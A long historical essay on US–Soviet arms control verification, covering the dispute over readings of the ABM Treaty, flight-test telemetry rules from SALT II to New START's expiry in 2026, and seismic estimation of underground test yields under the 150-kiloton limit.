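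The Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov proposed replacing this list with the general words "ABM systems and their components". On 15 September the American negotiator Sidney Graybeal asked what the new wording covered. According to the American record, Karpov agreed that it meant "any type of present or future components". Sofaer replied that Karpov might have meant better radars and interceptors rather than lasers. Graybeal told the Senate in 1988 that the conversation had been longer than the written record and that he had no doubt Karpov understood.

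In December, the American negotiator Raymond Garthoff suggested adding "currently" to Article II, reminding his Soviet counterparts that both sides recognised there could be future systems. They accepted the word the next day and said that some members of their delegation had strongly objected. Those objections suggest that the word made a difference. Sofaer's public excerpts left these remarks out.

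All of this comes from American notes and cables, so it is better evidence of what the Americans thought they had agreed than of what the Soviet delegation thought. Nitze, one of the American negotiators, publicly defended the narrow reading as late as May 1985 but came to support the broad one later that year. The other senior American negotiators rejected the broad reading.

The record of the 1972 Senate debate is stronger. Melvin Laird, then defence secretary, told senators in writing that the ban on developing space-based systems applied to lasers, but that fixed land-based lasers were exempt. Senator James Buckley, one of two senators who voted against the treaty, opposed it because it would prevent the testing of lasers in space. Sofaer at first claimed that this record supported him, but later withdrew the claim and blamed young lawyers on his staff. By May 1987, when he sent Congress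 another study, he was arguing that the treaty's language "is ambiguous and permits more than one plausible interpretation", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*.

Statements officials made before the dispute began are particularly useful because nobody then had a reason to slant them. In 1976, during later arms talks, an American negotiator suggested using "currently" in another definition. Karpov answered that the word suited the ABM Treaty because it had no end date. In June 1985, four months before McFarlane's broadcast, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, wrote in *Pravda* that the treaty's ban covered space-based laser and beam weapons. The same reading had appeared in American reports to Congress for years.

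Soviet practice was consistent with these statements. Nitze testified that the Soviet Union had kept to the narrow reading, and Sofaer acknowledged that he had no evidence to the contrary. This evidence was weaker than it might seem, because Soviet engineers were far from having an exotic weapon worth testing in space, but it undermined the claim that only the United States was holding back.

In March 1987 Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, published three studies, on the Senate debate, the two governments' later conduct and the negotiating record. He concluded that Sofaer's analysis was in "serious error" on each. He had already warned Reagan that acting on the broad reading would cause a constitutional confrontation, because a president could then tell the Senate that a treaty meant one thing and later decide that it meant another.

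Nunn and another senator, Carl Levin, then proposed using Congress's control of funding to enforce the narrow reading. Late in 1987, after a Republican filibuster, Congress passed a version of their proposal that limited SDI testing to experiments the Defense Department had described as complying with that reading, and it renewed the restriction every year. This prevented the administration from funding any test that depended on the broad reading, though it could still defend that reading in speeches.

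Congress's control of funding gave the treaty a form of enforcement that its text had not provided, because the Defense Department had to describe planned tests to Congress months or years before any Soviet satellite could have seen them. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable, and decisions such as the one to build the radar at Krasnoyarsk apparently got little scrutiny from outside the military.

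### One laser under two readings

Suppose the United States builds a powerful laser, fires it in a vacuum chamber on the ground, and then launches it into orbit to shoot at a rocket. The chamber test is research under either reading of the treaty. The orbital test is a field test of a space-based laser, and the two readings disagree about whether the treaty allows it.

| Work | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
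|---|---|---|
| Testing an ABM laser in a laboratory | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing a fixed ABM laser at an agreed range on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing an ABM laser in orbit | Banned | Allowed |
| Deploying an ABM laser in orbit | Banned | Banned unless both sides agree on limits |
| Testing ABM interceptor rockets in orbit | Banned | Banned |

On the narrow reading, the orbital test violates Article V if the laser can substitute for an interceptor. On the broad reading, Article V does not apply, because a laser is not one of the technologies of 1972. The United States could then test any number of such lasers, even enough to amount to a missile defence.

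SDI's plan for early deployment relied on small rockets in space that would destroy missiles by hitting them. Neither reading of the treaty allowed tests of these rockets, the space weapon that SDI expected to be ready first. Some supporters argued that the rockets were new because they used heat sensors and carried no nuclear warhead. Nitze disagreed because they were still interceptor missiles and engineers had understood the principle in 1972.

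The narrow reading also needed interpreting, because it applied only to a laser "capable of substituting for" an interceptor. A laser beam spreads with distance. If an orbiting laser could burn through a missile's skin in a tenth of a second from 100 km away, it would need ten seconds at 1,000 km, where its spot would be ten times as wide and cover 100 times the area. If missiles' engines burn for three minutes and aiming takes no time, the laser could in theory destroy 1,800 missiles at the shorter distance but only 18 at the longer one. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for when such a device becomes a substitute for an interceptor.

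The Defense Department relied on this gap when it planned Zenith Star, an experiment that never flew but would have put a laser of several megawatts and a four-metre mirror into orbit. According to a 1988 memorandum, the experiment would comply even with the narrow reading because the laser would be too dim and turn too slowly to replace an interceptor. It would fire at accelerating rockets, but they would be closer than real missiles, move more slowly relative to the laser and accelerate downward instead of upward. The direction of the rockets' flight was a weak reason for saying that the test had nothing to do with missiles.

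The Federation of American Scientists saw the same difficulty across the SDI programme. Many tests complied if officials read "ABM mode" and "capable of substituting for" loosely, but on a stricter reading many involved components with ABM capabilities. Brent Scowcroft, who became national security adviser in 1989, suggested a better question: "Would we raise objections if we saw the Soviets conducting the same test?" Asking it would at least have made each government apply the same standard to both sides.

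### "Laboratory" at Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They came close to agreeing on huge cuts in nuclear weapons and even discussed abolishing them. Gorbachev wanted both countries to promise that for ten years they would stay in the ABM Treaty and confine research and testing of space-based defences to laboratories. Reagan accepted the ten years but insisted on the right to test defences under the broad reading of the treaty and eventually to deploy them. Neither would give way over the word "laboratory", and the meeting ended without an agreement.

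Gorbachev's proposal to confine SDI work to laboratories was stricter than the narrow reading, which allowed some experiments in space as long as they did not involve an ABM component. In 1988, for example, the United States launched a satellite called Delta 181 to collect data for SDI without raising a serious treaty problem. Gorbachev's proposal might have prohibited that experiment.

The leaders also had not agreed on what counted as a laboratory. In April 1987 Gorbachev told Shultz that he meant research on the ground, including work at factories and test sites. This was much looser than the word had suggested at Reykjavik. It might also have been easier to verify, because outsiders can more easily tell whether something has gone into orbit than whether a building is a laboratory.

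Reagan probably did not need the freedom he was defending. The physicist Ashton Carter studied the planned tests for the administration and concluded, in a classified report, that SDI could address all its outstanding scientific questions within the narrow reading of the treaty. It could not build and test a full-scale weapon within that reading, and Reagan did not want to give up that option.

### From the narrow reading to withdrawal

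In July 1993 Bill Clinton's administration told the Senate that it accepted the narrow reading, which ended the dispute about lasers in space. The treaty also allowed defences against shorter-range missiles, such as those Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, as long as they could not counter strategic ones, but it set no test for telling the two kinds of defence apart. Even Bush's 1990 report had acknowledged that almost any air-defence missile had some ABM capability.

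The negotiators decided to use speed, which radars can measure during a flight test. Longer-range missiles generally arrive faster, and an intercontinental one arrives at around seven kilometres a second. The talks went slowly, producing a framework in November 1995, a summit statement in March 1997 and the final agreements on 26 September 1997, according to documents collected by the Federation of American Scientists.

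The agreements let each side deploy defences with interceptors that flew at up to three kilometres a second, provided that it did not test them against targets that flew faster than five kilometres a second or had a range of more than 3,500 km. The same limits on targets applied to faster interceptors, but the agreements did not automatically declare these lawful, and each government would have to judge whether its own complied. The agreements also banned space-based interceptors of this kind.

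These numbers were much easier to check than "capability", but they were somewhat artificial, because an interceptor that can hit a target moving at 4.9 kilometres a second would still be useful against one moving at 5.1. Classifying the faster interceptors, which were the most likely to work against strategic missiles, still depended on judgement. The agreements never took effect. Clinton did not submit them to the Senate, where many Republicans opposed the whole treaty.

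George W. Bush took office in 2001 intending to build a national missile defence against smaller powers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Pentagon reported in July, after a review, that its planned tests could soon violate the treaty. It listed three possible violations: starting work on a test site in Alaska, using ships' radars to track long-range targets, and operating ABM and other radars together during a test. The last was similar to what the United States had complained about in the SA-5 case. Officials said they would postpone or change the tests rather than break the treaty.

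Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. He said leaving would let the United States do the research, development and testing needed to find out whether a defence could work. The treaty had never limited research, and his officials had said it did not prevent laboratory work. But they wanted to test from ships and aircraft, which Article V had banned since 1972, and to deploy a nationwide defence if the tests succeeded.

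Article XV let either side leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared this treaty with several others and found that none set conditions for ending the agreement altogether. They mainly covered a state's withdrawal before the agreement had achieved its aim. The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day the Pentagon announced that it would build silos for interceptors in Alaska, and Russia withdrew from START II, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons.

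## 1972–2026: Limits on missile flight tests and the dispute over encrypted telemetry

While the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses, the United States and the Soviet Union were also negotiating limits on the missiles themselves. From 1979 their agreements restricted the development of new missiles as well as the number deployed. The negotiators based these restrictions on flight tests, which are very hard to hide. The two governments argued about what a flight had shown, but seldom about whether it had happened. Much of the evidence about a missile's performance was in radio signals that the testing side could encrypt.

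### Why a missile has to fly

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, has a range of more than 5,500 km. Its engines burn for a few minutes, and then it coasts through space for up to half an hour. Engineers can fire each engine on a stand and shake the guidance system in a laboratory, but they cannot reproduce the whole flight on the ground. The stages must separate cleanly while the missile is accelerating, and the upper engines must ignite where there is almost no air. The reentry vehicle, a heat-resistant shell around the warhead, must then survive the return through the atmosphere.

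New missiles often fail in their early flights, and engineers have to fly them again to check each repair. They then need more flights to estimate how reliable and accurate the missile will be. American and Soviet negotiators decided that a new missile's design should stop changing at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner.

Other countries could record each flight with their own instruments. American satellites detected the heat of the exhaust and so recorded when and where a missile had taken off and how long its engines burned. Soviet test missiles usually came down on the Kamchatka peninsula or in the Pacific. A large radar in the Aleutian Islands tracked them there, and ships with radars tracked the descent from closer in. Analysts can use radar to count the objects a missile releases and to measure how quickly the air slows a reentry vehicle. This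 helps them estimate its weight, since a heavy object loses less speed than a light one of the same shape.

### What telemetry gives away

A test missile destroys itself, so its engineers need it to broadcast measurements during the flight. These include acceleration, temperatures and stage separation times, according to *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), by the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. Anyone with a suitable antenna in the right place can record the broadcast.

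Understanding the recording is harder. The missile sends a stream of binary digits, grouped into words and then into frames, with a fixed pattern marking where each frame begins or ends. The engineers know which word in the frame is a fuel pressure and which is a temperature, but a foreign listener receives only unlabelled numbers. Analysts have to identify the readings by how they change during the flight. A reading that climbs as the fuel burns off and drops to zero when the engine stops is probably acceleration.

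Acceleration is particularly useful because it reveals changes in mass. Many long-range missiles carry a small final stage, called a bus, which points itself at one target after another and releases a reentry vehicle towards each. Acceleration is thrust divided by mass, so if the bus keeps its engine at constant thrust and its acceleration jumps from 1.00 to 1.11 m/s² just after a release, its new mass is 1.00/1.11, or about 90%, of the old one. Burning fuel also makes the bus lighter, but too gradually to cause such a jump.

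To convert that fraction into kilograms, the analysts need the thrust. If other readings show that the engine burns one kilogram of propellant a second and expels it at 2,500 metres a second, the thrust is 2,500 newtons. The bus therefore had a mass of 2,500 kg before the release and about 2,250 kg after it, so the object's mass was about 250 kg. If the bus releases two more objects of the same size, its acceleration rises to about 1.25 and then 1.43 m/s². The analysts can count the objects by counting the jumps in acceleration, and can calculate most of the missile's throw-weight from the masses.

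### The listening posts in Iran

A listening post has to be fairly near the launch site to pick up a missile's signals early in its flight, because radio waves travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the Earth hides a low missile from a distant antenna. If the post is at sea level 1,000 km away, the missile rises above the horizon at an altitude of about 80 km. If the post is 3,000 km away, the missile has to climb to almost 800 km, and by then its main engines have stopped.

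The United States had two posts in northern Iran, one of them roughly 1,000 km from the main Soviet test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It lost both in early 1979, after the Iranian revolution, when the SALT II negotiations were almost complete. The treaty was the first to depend heavily on the details of flight tests.

American officials gave different estimates of how long the damage would last. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said it would take about a year to recover enough coverage to verify the treaty. Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, had reportedly told senators that the country could not replace everything it had lost until 1984. The two estimates are compatible, because the posts had collected more than was needed to verify the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* likewise distinguishes the information a government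 needs to check a treaty from the larger amount it wants for intelligence. By the early 1980s, posts that the United States had set up with the Chinese government in western China had made up for part of the loss.

### One new missile each

The Interim Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 along with the ABM Treaty, froze the number of missile launchers but left both sides largely free to improve the missiles inside them. Both were fitting missiles with MIRVs, multiple reentry vehicles that could each hit a separate target. In March 1977 Jimmy Carter's government proposed a much tighter deal that included an annual quota of ICBM flight tests, but the Soviet Union rejected the whole package.

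Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. The text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) lets each side flight-test and deploy one new type of "light" ICBM. A missile counted as new if it differed from the types flown by 1 May 1979 in any of these respects:

- its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5%
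- the number of stages
- the use of liquid or solid propellant in any stage

Engineers could adjust the one permitted new missile during its early flights. After the 25th launch, or the last launch before deployment, its dimensions and weights had to stay within 5% of the values it had reached by then. Without this clause, a state might have developed a second missile and called it a version of the first.

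Foreign instruments could measure most of these features, at least roughly, but the definition left out accuracy, one of the main things designers wanted to improve. An engineer could put a better guidance system into an old missile without making it a new type under SALT II. The treaty restricted the size and general design of new missiles much more than their quality.

Satellites cannot count the warheads inside a closed missile, so the negotiators also based warhead rules on flight tests. If one missile of a type had flown with MIRVs, SALT II treated every missile of that type as having them. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more reentry vehicles than it had already carried in a test, which was ten for the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18. The number tested could be higher than the number deployed. The United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven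 reentry vehicles but deployed it with no more than three, and it promised to keep to three.

A state might have tried to get around the limit by making a bus practise extra releases without dropping anything. SALT II therefore counted the manoeuvres a bus made to aim and release a reentry vehicle, whether or not it released one. A bus that released ten vehicles and then repeated the manoeuvres twice would have broken the limit of ten. Telemetry was a good way to detect the extra manoeuvres, because a radar would have seen only ten objects.

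The treaty required advance notice of ICBM launches but exempted single launches from test ranges if the missile stayed over national territory. A missile from Tyuratam could fly thousands of kilometres to Kamchatka without leaving the Soviet Union, so the exemption covered many of the most important Soviet tests.

### When encryption "impedes" verification

The Soviet Union began encrypting some of its telemetry in the 1970s, and in 1978, during the SALT II talks, it encrypted much of the data from tests of the SS-18. American negotiators wanted to restrict encryption without banning it altogether. Each side had legitimate reasons to keep some measurements secret, since telemetry can help an enemy estimate a missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit.

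Their compromise allowed each side to transmit telemetry however it liked, including in code, but banned deliberate denial of telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance" with the treaty. It did not list the measurements that verification required. The Congressional Research Service points out that this left the testing country to decide what to encrypt.

The country testing a missile knew what it had encrypted, but the other side had to show that it needed data it could not read. Suppose a Soviet missile broadcasts 50 measurements and American analysts have worked out that number 17 is acceleration. In the next test, number 17 is encrypted. If the United States complains about that measurement, it reveals that it can receive the signal and has identified the measurement. Soviet engineers can then hide it more carefully in future tests. If the United States complains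 only about too much encryption in general, the Soviet Union can reply that the treaty permits encryption.

The two governments had roughly this argument in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled complaints. Soviet officials asked which data the United States was missing. American officials did not want to give them a list, and they had good reason to protect the methods that were still secret. The Soviet Union had already learned a good deal about American methods from Christopher Boyce, an American contractor's employee who sold it documents in the mid-1970s about satellites that could intercept telemetry.

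In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance (Reagan Library, 1984). It concluded that the "nature and extent" of encryption on new missiles deliberately impeded verification and so violated SALT II. That finding depended on whether the missing measurements mattered for verification. The published summary did not identify them, so outsiders had to take the finding largely on trust.

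According to a later White House directive, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), officials had raised every suspected violation with Moscow except for two sensitive issues. Those issues may have had nothing to do with telemetry, but they show that a government can suspect a violation and still decide not to raise it.

SALT II's legal status made the dispute harder to settle. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to delay considering the treaty, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* recounts, and the Senate never approved it. Reagan said in 1982 that the United States would not undercut the agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. His government therefore called Soviet encryption before 1981 a breach of a legal obligation and encryption after that a breach of a political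 commitment.

### Was the SS-25 a second new type?

The Soviet Union first flew a large ICBM, the SS-24, in October 1982 and declared it to be its one new type. In February 1983 it began testing the SS-25, a smaller solid-fuel missile that carried one warhead and could travel on a road vehicle. According to the State Department, the Soviet Union called the SS-25 a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The United States disagreed because the two missiles differed in throw-weight.

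Under the 5% rule, the Soviet claim depended on how much the older missile, the SS-13, could carry. The Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2PM* gives the SS-25 a throw-weight of 1,000 kg. For that to be within 5% of the SS-13's throw-weight, the SS-13 would have needed a throw-weight of at least 952 kg. Its published throw-weight is usually about 600 kg, which would make the SS-25's about two-thirds larger.

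Soviet officials said that the Americans had the wrong figure for the SS-13. They had some grounds for saying so, because the Soviet Union had tested that missile many years before and SALT II included no agreed table of throw-weights. Its shared database listed how many weapons each side had. The two governments had agreed to measure a change of 5% without agreeing on the starting value. If their estimates for both missiles could be wrong by 10%, analysts could not have told a lawful difference of 4% from an unlawful one of 6%, but they could still have recognised a difference of two-thirds. The Soviet claim would be right only if the usual figure for the SS-13 were about 350 kg too low, which seems unlikely.

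The United States had another argument in case the SS-25 did count as an old type. SALT II required the reentry vehicle on an existing single-warhead ICBM with a targeting stage to make up at least half of the throw-weight. The negotiators wanted to stop either side from testing a missile with one small warhead and enough spare capacity to add more later. According to Reagan's report, the SS-25's reentry vehicle made up less than half, so the missile broke the treaty's terms even if it was an old type.

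The evidence was thin at first. In January 1984 Reagan called the SS-25 only a "probable" violation of the new-type rule and said the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous". The finding about the reentry vehicle came from the one test for which data were available. By February 1985, according to the Reagan Library (1985), he had dropped the word "probable". In an October speech reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed that the Soviet Union was deploying the missile. The White House directive that December called the evidence "convincing" and said it came from nearly three years of tests.

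This progress made the American complaint about encryption slightly harder to defend. If analysts could measure the SS-25's throw-weight well enough to be sure of a violation, the Soviet Union could argue that its encryption had not impeded verification. The United States could reasonably answer that encryption had delayed the finding and made it less certain. The analysts became confident only when the missile was about to enter service or already in service. Nitze's standard required detecting a violation in time to respond, and encryption could prevent that without hiding the violation forever.

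People outside the U.S. government disagreed about how serious the alleged violations were. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) argued that there was "much less than meets the eye" in Reagan's charges, most of which concerned legal and technical issues at the edges of the treaties. But it also said the Soviet Union was obviously trying to exploit loopholes with both the SS-25 and its encryption. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the December 1985 findings as an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*.

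The 1985 findings included a new charge that the Soviet Union had concealed which launcher belonged to which missile during SS-25 tests. SALT II also banned this kind of concealment. The charge mattered because the treaty limited launchers, which satellites could generally see more easily than the missiles inside them.

The American government had an interest in the charge against the SS-25, which made it easier to justify a second new missile type of its own. It had used its allowance of one new type on the large MX, later called Peacekeeper, and was also developing a small mobile missile. The throw-weight estimate could still have been right, but a joint technical finding would have persuaded more people than an accusation from one side. Reagan abandoned SALT II in 1986, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the SS-25 and encryption among his reasons.

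### START I and open telemetry

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, on 31 July 1991. It replaced the clause about impeding verification with a simpler rule. During almost every flight test of an ICBM or a submarine-launched missile, the testing side had to make measurements on board and broadcast all of them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the treaty banned encryption, jamming and the use of a narrow radio beam that distant receivers would miss. It also banned encapsulation, which means recording data on board without broadcasting it, for instance in a recoverable capsule.

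A government that found encrypted telemetry now only had to show that the test did not qualify for one of the listed exceptions. It no longer had to explain why it needed the data. It could complain without revealing which measurements it understood, so complaining did much less harm to its intelligence work.

The other side's listening posts could be too far away to receive everything that was openly broadcast, so the testing side also had to hand over recordings of the whole flight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information* sets a deadline of 65 days after the test, extended from the original 50. If the tapes were incomplete or unreadable, the receiving side could ask for an explanation or new copies.

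The tapes would have been little use without an explanation of their format, so the testing side had to describe how many bits made up a word, how many words made up a frame, where each measurement was, and how the missile's equipment had compressed or converted the numbers. It had to name only the measurements that showed acceleration, the separation of stages and the release of reentry vehicles.

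The testing side also had to calculate a complete record of the missile's acceleration, with at least five values a second and a precision better than 0.1 m/s². The jump of 0.11 m/s² in the earlier example would barely exceed that margin, so the record alone might have left an analyst unsure about a small release. But the tapes also contained the release times and the original measurements, so the analyst could compare all three.

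These rules are a practical answer to the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that monitoring reveals more than compliance. The two sides labelled the measurements the treaty needed and left foreign analysts to work out many of the rest. Neither side had to explain the format of data from inside the reentry vehicle. They still revealed far more than under SALT II, because the raw broadcast included nearly everything.

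START I allowed a few exceptions:

- As a reentry vehicle comes down, hot, electrically charged gas blocks its radio signals. The testers could record its measurements on board during this period, but had to hand over the recording if they recovered it.
- The American Minuteman II, an old missile designed to store its reentry data, could do so throughout the flight, because changing it would have been expensive.
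- The testers could encrypt data from missiles of former and retired types, and from up to two flights a year of a single existing type. Even then they could encrypt only data about the front section, which carries the reentry vehicles, and only after it had separated from the rest of the missile.

Once a state had chosen a type of missile for its two encrypted flights each year, it had to stay with that type until it retired it. This made it hard to use the exception to hide the development of a new missile.

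Each side could check the other's tapes against its own recordings. US officials explained how this was useful in a commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*. When a reentry vehicle stored data on board, the testers had to broadcast its measurements from before and after the blackout whenever possible, which would help show that the tape was authentic. The commentary also acknowledged that engineers could in principle leave out a revealing sensor, because the treaty did not require any particular measurement on board. They would still have had to supply the record of acceleration, from engineering estimates if necessary, and without measurements they would have learned less from their own test.

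The exchange needed a surprising amount of ordinary technical help. American and Russian recorders used different tapes and formats, so each government had to demonstrate its equipment and give the other a set of playback machines. The two governments later agreed on how to handle installation, training and spare parts.

Both governments said they would voluntarily stop encrypting and jamming telemetry from their missile tests 120 days after signing the treaty, without waiting for it to take effect. Open telemetry worked partly because the treaty was better drafted and partly because relations had improved a great deal since the SS-25 dispute. The Congressional Research Service reports that most analysts thought the exchange helped each side understand the other's missiles. It may also have discouraged both from assuming the worst.

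### New START keeps the exchange but drops the limits

START I expired in December 2009. During the talks on its successor, New START, Russia strongly resisted another full exchange of telemetry. Russia was developing new missiles, while the United States was only testing old ones occasionally, so even under equal rules Russia would have revealed much more than it learned.

The United States could concede on telemetry because New START, which the two presidents signed in April 2010, no longer limited the research. The treaty did not restrict new types of missile or their throw-weight, and it did not count warheads by the number tested. The State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation said telemetry was not needed to verify any of the treaty's limits. The two sides kept a small exchange of telemetry for the sake of openness.

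| | SALT II (1979) | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on new missile types | One new light ICBM each | Limits on throw-weight and warheads, but no quota of one new type | None |
| Encryption | Allowed unless it impeded verification | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Banned only on launches that a side might offer for exchange |
| Recordings | None | Almost every flight test | Equal numbers, for up to five launches a year |
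| Data for interpreting them | None | Required | Required for the launches exchanged |

Each year the two sides agreed on how many of the previous year's launches to share telemetry from, and each then chose which of its own to share. The treaty's telemetry annex, as published by the Defense Department, barred a state from encrypting telemetry from a launch it might offer, but let it deny access to data from any other launch by any method. A state therefore had to decide before a test whether to keep the data secret. To protect a new missile, a state could encrypt the data from all of that missile's flights and share data from an older one.

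The two sides also agreed to share telemetry on far fewer launches than the maximum of five. They exchanged telemetry on one 2011 launch each, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet that thought this defeated much of the purpose. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reports that they again agreed on one each for 2012. One flight a year, chosen by the side that conducted it, reveals very little about a research programme. New START did not limit that research, so the small sample did not weaken any rule in the treaty, but it left each side knowing less about what the other might build next.

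New START took effect on 5 February 2011. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended it by five years, the only extension it allowed, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) records. On 21 February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits but stopped providing the data the treaty required. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and in June 2023 began to withhold its own telemetry. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

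### What can still be seen in late 2026

New START's expiry removed the last of these treaty rules on telemetry. Russia and the United States are now free to encrypt the telemetry from every missile test. The treaty's duty of non-interference ended too, so a state that jams the instruments monitoring its missile tests would no longer violate a strategic arms treaty.

Each country can still detect the other's tests, even if its analysts cannot decode the telemetry. They can estimate roughly how far a new missile has progressed from the number of flights, the distance flown and the number of obvious failures. They will have more trouble determining its throw-weight or how many warheads it is meant to carry.

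Some advance notice of launches also survives, under a 1988 agreement that does not depend on New START. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every ICBM and submarine-launched missile launch, including the date, the launch area and the expected impact area. The agreement covers flights over national territory, which SALT II had exempted. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue to send these notices. Their main purpose is to stop anyone from mistaking a test for an attack, but they also help the other side have its instruments ready.

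Private companies now collect some of the evidence that only governments once collected. In September 2024, commercial satellite photographs showed a large crater where a test silo had stood at Plesetsk, in northern Russia. Independent analysts concluded that a test of the Sarmat, Russia's new heavy ICBM, had probably failed. The photographs could not show what had gone wrong inside the missile or what it had been built to carry.

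## 1974–1990: Measuring underground tests against a 150-kiloton limit

While they were limiting missile flights, the United States and the Soviet Union also tried to limit the underground nuclear explosions that the 1963 treaty had left legal. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017).

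Under the 150-kiloton limit, a test of 140 kilotons was legal but one of 160 was not, so each government had to work out how large the other's explosions were. Detecting tests of that size was no longer a problem. Seismometers in Norway later recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 km away, and muffling an explosion in a cavity was not practical above about 10 kilotons.

The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the delegations left a blank space in the text where the 150-kiloton limit would go, because Nixon and Brezhnev were to settle the number in person. The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, and both countries used the delay to carry out tests above it. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for single explosions with peaceful purposes, such as excavation, so that neither side could pass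 off a large weapon test as engineering.

Neither country ratified the treaties for years, although in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ratification would have led the two sides to exchange geological data about their test sites and the yields of two explosions from each geologically distinct area. The US Senate delayed approval partly because it doubted that American scientists could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. Because of the delay, those scientists did not receive data that would have helped them measure the tests more accurately.

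### From magnitude to yield

To estimate a yield, seismologists start with the seismic magnitude, usually calculated from P-waves because distant stations can record them even from small explosions. At a test site where they know some of the yields, they plot each explosion's magnitude against the logarithm of its yield. The points lie close to a straight line:

m = a + b log Y

Here m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the increase in magnitude when the yield grows tenfold. Seismologists can then estimate an unknown yield by turning the formula round:

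Y = 10^((m − a)/b)

Both constants depend on where the explosion happens. Hard or wet rock passes on more of the energy than dry rock with gas-filled pores. *Yield estimation using regional mb(Pn)*, a study of Nevada tests, found that one formula could cover explosions above and below the water table if it included a term for those pores. Even then, three parts of the same test site gave systematically different results.

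A commonly used formula for the seismic magnitude m of a Nevada test with a yield of Y kilotons is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y. For the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, it is m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, so a Soviet test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit has a magnitude of about 6.08. The Nevada formula converts that magnitude to a yield of about 465 kilotons, more than three times the limit. Other fits quoted by the National Academies give about 420 kilotons. With the first pair of formulas, an analyst who applied the Nevada formula to Soviet tests would have judged any test above about 44 kilotons to be over the limit.

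American analysts knew about this problem and subtracted a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes before using the Nevada formula. They did not know exactly how much to subtract, and a difference of a tenth of a magnitude unit could make a lawful test look like a violation. The estimated yield of the lawful test in the example is about 265 kilotons with a correction of 0.2, about 200 with 0.3, and 150 with 0.4.

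### Hot rock under Nevada

The difference between the two sites comes mainly from the upper mantle, the layer beneath the Earth's crust. The western United States is geologically active, and the mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of P-waves. The mantle under Kazakhstan is older, colder and more rigid, so P-waves from an explosion of the same size arrive stronger.

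Seismologists could test this explanation without entering the Soviet Union. Surface waves, and related waves called Lg that travel through the crust, largely bypass the hot mantle. Among explosions with equally strong surface waves, P-wave magnitudes were 0.3 to 0.4 units higher at the Soviet site than in Nevada. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity also pointed to hot rock under the western United States. The evidence was strong but indirect, because nobody in the West had measured the yield of a Soviet test at the test site.

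Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, described the bias to the American government's arms control agency in a 1977 report. Evernden and Marsh (1987) were still explaining it in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, government-supported scientific panels repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government increased it several times. The CIA reportedly made one such change in early 1986, which lowered its yield estimates for large Soviet tests by about a fifth.

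### A "likely violation"

In his January 1984 report on Soviet compliance, President Reagan called the evidence on nuclear testing ambiguous but concluded that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit. He made the same charge in March 1987, after the CIA had revised its method.

His administration's case rested partly on several Soviet tests whose magnitudes were well above those of American tests at 150 kilotons. That comparison depended on the bias correction. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues used a correction of 0.35 and estimated the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 at 140 to 161 kilotons, with an average of 150. They chose that correction to make the P-waves agree with the surface waves, so this agreement did not independently confirm their estimates.

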